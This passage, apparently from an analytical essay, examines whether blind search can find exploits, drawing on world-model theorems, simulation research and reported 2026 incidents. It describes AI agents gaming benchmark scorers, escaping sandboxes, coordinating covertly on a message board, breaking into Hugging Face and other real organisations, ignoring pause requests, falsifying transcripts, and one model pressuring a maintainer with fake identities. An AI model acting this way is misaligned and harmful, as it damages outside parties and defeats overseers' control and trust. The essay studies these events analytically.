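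A small experiment suggests something similar holds for less capable agents. Richens and colleagues trained agents on records of random actions in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. The estimates derived from their choices still had a low average error, which fell as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

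### Hidden states and random choices

An attacker can rarely see the whole state of a target. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The extension requires δ to be below 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin between two alternatives could reach half the best success rate without revealing anything. For goals of depth 2n + 1, the new limit is:

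|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)L / n] + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log[2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)]

With P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and a depth of 101, the largest error is about 0.10, compared with 0.06 in the original theorem. Cifuentes also proved that, for agents that don't choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model, while the original proof used goals with a huge number of alternatives.

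The extension covers even an agent that can't see anything, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. The goals have no deadline, so the best such agent makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until it succeeds, perhaps without noticing. Cifuentes suggests that the result might not hold if slow agents lost points. An attacker who wanders around a bank's network at random will probably be caught, so we can learn little about real attacks from the extension.

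### One exploit or many goals

None of this rules out search without understanding. A fuzzer only has to find crashes in one program, not pursue other goals on request. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent needs no world model if all its goals concern the immediate result of its next action. It only has to know which action is most likely to work, and an observer can't infer from its choices how likely that is. A single-step exploit is a goal of this kind. The theorem also doesn't cover a search that finds a longer exploit once, because the search needs only one sequence that works, while the theorem's agent has to choose well for any goal it is given.

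Agents that are reliable at some things fall between these extremes. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state and goal can't maintain any fixed standard across goals of every depth. But if it is reliable at goals that depend on one particular step, it must have an accurate estimate for that step, though it can be completely wrong about everything else. A thief's program might therefore predict exactly what one payment function will do without having a model of what a bank is.

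The theorem also concerns what a capable agent ends up with, so the agent could start without a world model. A search could begin without understanding and record so many results that the record became a world model in this sense. But this could require a very large number of trials. An environment with 20 states and five actions has at most 2,000 probabilities to learn, while one with a million states and 100 actions could have up to 100 trillion.

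The theorem most strongly supports the reply to the argument when an attacker has many unfamiliar targets and only one attempt at each. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent needs a world model if it must succeed at varied goals without repeated attempts, perhaps because failure would kill it.

### Letting a simulator do the predicting

A searcher with no model of its own can use a simulator as one by running its trials there. For a program or a blockchain contract, the simulator can be an exact copy, which can be made without understanding the system. An exploit found in an exact copy will work unchanged on the original as long as the original is in the same state.

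Nobody can copy a robot or a power grid like this. Whoever builds the simulator has to write equations for how the parts behave, and the equations are always partly wrong. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025), simulators typically treat parts that bend as rigid, simplify friction, and leave out the drop in a battery's voltage when the motors work hard. A search keeps whatever raises its score, including anything that exploits these mistakes.

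Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, used simulation to evolve gaits for a four-legged robot with eight motors, then tried the best ones on the real robot. Two numbers determined each gait, and its score was the distance the robot covered in ten seconds. Over ten runs, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in simulation but only 411 in reality. The simulator was bad at predicting when feet would slip, and small errors had large effects on gaits that kept the robot off balance.

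Because there were only two numbers to vary, Mouret and colleagues could run 5,500 tests on the real robot and 5,500 in simulation, and map the results of each. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have only one important one. The high-scoring areas overlapped in just one small region, but gaits in that region covered more than 900 millimetres both in simulation and on the real robot.

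They then changed the search to also estimate how well the simulator would predict each gait, using about ten tests on the real robot. It looked for gaits that scored well on both measures. According to *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), the resulting gait covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. It was slightly slower in simulation than the gaits that exploited the simulator's errors, but well over twice as fast on the real robot.

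Ten real trials are far fewer than 5,500, and some attackers could manage that many, though each one would still risk alerting the owners.

### What carries over, and why

The simulator doesn't have to be exact, because a behaviour that still works when conditions change a little can also work despite the simulator's errors. Engineers therefore vary things like friction and weight at random during training, so that only robust behaviours score well. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that learned to walk this way in simulation, then walked on uneven and slippery laboratory floors without further training. When the researchers altered its hardware and sent it over rough terrain, every version trained with the standard kind of variation fell.

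Good results in simulation don't guarantee good results in reality, even with recent methods. In *HuGo* (2026), language models wrote control programs for a similar robot. For each of two tasks, the researchers ran the three programs that did best in simulation 15 times each on the real robot. The best program for one task succeeded 14 times and the best for the other ten times, both close to their rates in simulation, but some of the others did worse than in simulation.

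The test of success can be wrong too. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a simulator that counts a part as inserted once it reaches the right depth, even though it wouldn't stay there in a real fixture. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) found that learning agents could complete tasks even when the simulated objects moved in physically implausible ways.

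An exploit found in a simulator should carry over fairly well to the real system if it works under a wide range of conditions. But many exploits need exact timing or push the system far outside its normal range. These probably won't carry over, because simulators tend to be least accurate in those conditions. The simulator may also leave out the real flaw. Thompson's evolved circuit seemed to use effects that engineers normally ignore, so a search in an ordinary circuit simulator probably couldn't have found it.

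Mouret and colleagues credit the accuracy of simulators like theirs to physicists' work on moving bodies since the seventeenth century. Their search method didn't include any knowledge of mechanics, but it relied on a simulator built with that knowledge. This supports the reply's claim that search in the physical world needs a world model, though someone else can build the model. That requirement offers limited reassurance, because once experts have published a good simulator, people with no expertise can search it for weaknesses.

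Machines can now learn to simulate systems as well, without anyone writing rules for each one. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models trained on more than ten million records of interactions to predict what a terminal, website, phone or operating system will show after each action. Other AI agents practised inside these simulations, and in some tests they did better than agents that had practised only on real systems. The Qwen Team suggests using the models where real trials are infeasible, for example because the software is private or an action can't be undone. An attacker might use them for the same reason. But the models predict what a system of that kind would probably do, so they are likely to miss a flaw peculiar to one bank's software.

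### When a language model proposes and a program scores

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve combines evolution with language models. The user supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program. The evolution works as usual, except that a language model makes the changes. It reads some of the best programs so far and writes altered versions.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answers to most of them and improved on several. They usually had it evolve programs that searched for an answer, rather than programs that wrote one down directly. Each search program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and could test millions of candidates in that time. The language model therefore did the job that Marks assigns to the programmer,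 steering a crude search towards the goal.

AlphaEvolve also exploited loopholes in the evaluators, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems, for instance, require a function that is never negative. A simple evaluator can check only a finite number of points, so a function that dips below zero only between those points will pass. Other solutions exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the set-up.

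This is specification gaming, but it is hard to tell how much the search contributed and how much the language model did. Selection would keep a cheating program however it was produced, but a model that knows mathematics and code will write a working one much sooner than random changes would. These cases therefore show that informed search finds loopholes, but they are weaker evidence about search without understanding.

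Georgiev and colleagues also measured how much a better-informed model helps. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per unit of text. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model solved the problem for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price, a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the cheap model couldn't find the most elaborate solutions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models suggested more varied ideas.

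Small hints greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. One problem was to find as small a set of points as possible. When the researchers told AlphaEvolve that a certain smaller size was achievable, without saying how, it immediately began to find much better sets and eventually reached that size. It also did better when an expert on the problem instructed it. An attacker who knows that a system has a certain kind of flaw might get a similar advantage, because in both cases the hint helps determine when to keep searching.

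The approach depends on a score that rewards small improvements. In a problem about cylinders that all have to touch one another, a score based on the distances between them worked better than counting how many touched. AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled without such a score, and many exploits don't have one.

### Do language models already have a world model?

If a language model has a world model, AlphaEvolve and Mythos Preview are not examples of search without understanding. Researchers disagree about whether language models have world models. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) describes a debate between people who call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning they only recombine patterns in text, and people who think world models emerge inside them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts the computer scientist Yann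 LeCun among the strongest sceptics, because he holds that models generating text one piece at a time lack world models in principle.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give the sceptics some of their best evidence. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet and looked for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The formulas they found were nonsensical and different for each of five groups of solar systems, and some didn't include distance.

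They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on records of games usually proposed legal moves, but when they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong. The wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the right one, so the network seemed to have learned just enough about the board to do its original task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure with planets to Vafa and colleagues' setup, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated code. The network therefore had to learn which bins were next to each other. When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training data, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newton's forces.

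This is good evidence that such networks can, in principle, learn a world model. But Liu and colleagues already knew that a planet's next position depends only on its last two, if the time between positions is short. They describe their changes as simple and general, which seems fair, but Marks could reply that the programmers had once again supplied part of the understanding.

These networks were fairly small and were trained on only one kind of data. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested general language models on predicting what would happen after each action in several text-based environments. In a simulated household, the leading models at the time predicted the exact result in 35% to 65% of cases without any examples. The best reached 77% with three examples. Two much smaller models trained on 40,000 records of the household got over 99% right.

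Li and colleagues then had AI agents act inside one of these trained models, and replayed the same actions in the real environment. In the household, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that worked in the real environment from the start. In an online shop, where search results vary much more, the figure was 67%. So language models can be good enough to plan with when the rules are strict and the training data covers the situation. But an exploit often puts a system into a state that hardly anyone has recorded, where predictions are probably worse.

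*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that current agents have only implicit, fragmented world models, spread across the network, its instructions and its tools. This middle position fits the mixed evidence best.

Part of the disagreement is about words, because "world model" has no settled meaning (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Richens and colleagues require only accurate predictions of what happens next, while Vafa and colleagues require knowledge that carries over to new tasks. A network that predicts orbits almost perfectly but gets gravity wrong does well by the first standard and fails the second. Accurate predictions are often enough for an attacker, who needs to know what a function will do with a certain input but may not need to know why.

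If language models do have world models, their exploits don't show that search without understanding is enough, and are consistent with the reply's claim that difficult exploits require a world model. But that would be little reassurance, because machines would already have the world model that the reply says they need.

If language models only match patterns, then a pattern-matcher took complete control of a FreeBSD server, which is the strongest evidence so far that search without understanding can find dangerous exploits. A sceptic who holds this view of the models can't also say that finding such exploits takes real understanding. They could still expect the models to do badly on systems unlike any in their training data, which would give defenders a reason to use unusual designs. But OpenAI's attacks on Linux used previously unknown techniques, so relying on unusual designs would be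 risky.

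## What do the AI break-ins of 2026 show?

Mythos Preview attacked FreeBSD because researchers had asked it to find and exploit flaws, but in July 2026 OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. They were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program and bring back a secret string called a flag. Many of the agents looked for a way to cheat instead, and hundreds of them ended up breaking into the company. This was specification gaming, like Sims's falling towers, but it harmed a company outside the test.

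### Five days in July

OpenAI let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone and without internet access. Some found they could leave each other messages on an internal service, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there. Agents also used previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 took part in all.

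The agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems and took credentials for several services. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym and a related benchmark, according to the company's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement, and had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

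OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alarm about activity in its own systems. By then, agents had gained full control of a research cluster there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent leaving messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't realise what was going on.

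OpenAI restricted access to the internal research model that had done most of the hacking and paused some of its training of new models. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. The agents ran with fewer safeguards than customers get. In later tests, OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup could make this kind of attack over 100 times rarer.

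### They already had the answers

METR, which could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, found that most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the ExploitGym benchmark's scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Hugging Face thought that they had come to steal the benchmark's solutions. Within four hours of the first message, agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. But they had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw.

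OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. The flags would have passed, and days of hacking did nothing for the agents' scores.

A cruder search that could see its scores would have done less harm here. It would have submitted a flag and got full marks, and going further could not have raised its score. The agents went further because they had a wrong theory of the scorer. In the market simulations, too, a learner with no model sometimes did better than a method that relied on a bad model.

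Some security experts blamed the instructions. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face weren’t just* quotes Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, as saying that the model "was doing what it was asked". That is hard to reconcile with what the agents wrote, since some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined in anyway, while others called it unethical and refused. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack quickly took part.

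### How much was trial and error?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took from 9 to 13 July, or nearly three a minute. It said most "went nowhere". The company thought the individual weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have found them. In its view, the agents got through because they tried so many paths and replaced the failed ones so quickly.

Fuzzing, though, takes far more attempts than 17,600. A fuzzer running 1,000 inputs a second would reach that number in 18 seconds, and Google's fuzzers needed about a trillion inputs per bug. The count leaves out everything the agents did inside OpenAI's systems, as well as actions that Hugging Face couldn't recover. But the true count would have to be millions of times higher to look like blind search.

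The number of agents probably mattered more. If each agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there was about a 95% chance that at least one of 30,000 would. An agent that found something useful could also tell the others on the message board, which Böhme and Falk's unconnected fuzzers couldn't do.

The tasks also made cheating more likely, because when a task has no honest solution, a persistent search can only succeed by cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR says that the agents who started looking for cheats usually had impossible tasks, in which nobody could exploit the specified flaw in the required way.

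OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its test environment and join the message board.

Earlier training had rewarded this kind of probing. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. It took over the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model.

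This fits Gui's account of shortcuts learned in training, in which a model can learn to probe without understanding why probing works. OpenAI says only that the training "may have contributed" to the attack. A firmer conclusion would require comparing the model with a similar one that was never rewarded for probing.

### How much was understanding?

Reinforcement learning may explain why the agents kept looking for a way round the task, but not how they broke into Hugging Face. They had no score to guide them during the attack, so a search that kept only the steps that raised its score would have discarded every step.

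The agents judged each step by what it would let them do next. A search can't make use of a credential if it has no information about what credentials open. As in the earlier example of layered defences, an attack takes far fewer attempts if the attackers can tell when they have got through each layer. A fuzzer gets this signal from a tool that somebody built for it, whereas the agents had to recognise progress themselves on systems they had never seen.

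The task didn't mention Hugging Face, but agents also inferred that, because the site hosts AI datasets, it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs. They then combined several flaws in different organisations' systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted at least three of these flaws that were previously unknown.

Some agents gave up their own chance of success by deliberately ending their runs or breaking their own tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer or the test environment would react. One agent organised much of the work and, by METR's estimate, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the message board while it was active. Selection on each agent's own score would have eliminated this behaviour, unless earlier training had rewarded cooperation. OpenAI thinks earlier training did, because the company trains its models to work in teams on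 some tasks.

The agents also showed some foresight about damage, using the target's own simulator to avoid harmful trials. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to the company's cloud service, they asked for it to be simulated rather than run.

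The agents were still often muddled. They got in one another's way, ignored requests to pause and took orders from other agents without asking who had authorised them. One agent that had hesitated to run unauthorised code went ahead after another agent wrote "GO".

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI models that they describe as often unreliable. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the messages clearly show that the agents planned and divided up the work.

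### Real companies mistaken for a simulation

The attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests. In 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, it found six in which they had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models had to find a hidden flag on a simulated network. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular.

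| Model | What it did | Result | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target | Took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious package in a public software library | The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
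| Internal research model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets | Broke into one company's application | Stopped |

None of these models had to break out of anything, and they used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

Mythos 5 had an accurate model of what its package would do. It wrote that publishing it on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the year on the computers was 2026. Its model of the attack was still accurate enough to harm the victims. Lu and colleagues' theorem allows for a system that is right about an attack and wrong about its own situation.

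OpenAI's models made the same mistake in another of Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) says one of them exploited a basic flaw in a real website that happened to have the same name as a fictional target.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but AISI counted attempts as well as successful break-ins, and its models had internet access from the start.

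In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused harm.

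Trial and error works poorly for deceiving a maintainer, because there are few maintainers to try, each one remembers the last attempt, and a clumsy message puts everybody on guard. Mythos 5 could attempt it only because it had some idea of what a maintainer would find convincing. The attempt still failed, as the reply to the argument would predict, because it was slow and visible and faced a watchful person. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

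As at OpenAI, part of the cause was that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI isn't sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so it is too early to say how often they would act this way knowing that real people were involved.

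### Could anyone have seen it coming?

Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after OpenAI's announcement, argues that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out such an attack. Several independent tests had already shown that the leading models could find and exploit flaws in real software. AISI had found that Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a task it thought would take human experts several working days. GPT-5.6 Sol had also found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices in a benchmark by Irregular.

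This is convincing about ability, and there was also an earlier hint about behaviour. When AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, the model tried to get into the testing system itself. But the tests that Epoch AI lists provide much less evidence about whether separate agents would find one another and form teams. The Hugging Face attack surprised one of the outside investigators, who called it a "major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

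If Epoch AI is right that scores on tests of hacking skill were the best warning of this attack, then skill probably mattered more than the number of attempts. Much weaker models could already use prolonged trial and error, as could fuzzers long before them.

### The premise that gains most

These cases support the argument's second premise, that real systems have flaws their designers did not foresee. Krakovna and colleagues had to illustrate this premise with an imaginary traffic system, but the OpenAI agents found security holes in the live systems of two technology companies while trying to get a better score on a test. The cases also show that specification gaming happens outside simulators and games.

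The break-ins give little support to the third premise, that search needs only trials and a test of success. The agents at Hugging Face had relatively few trials and no working test of success, and made up for both with what they knew about software, benchmarks and one another. Someone who denies that language models understand anything would describe this differently, but would still have to admit that the agents did things no fuzzer can do.

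In the run closest to search without understanding, Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one of them with well-known techniques. An ordinary program could have tried the same techniques on the same targets, but it would not have recognised that the company was real and stopped, as the model did.
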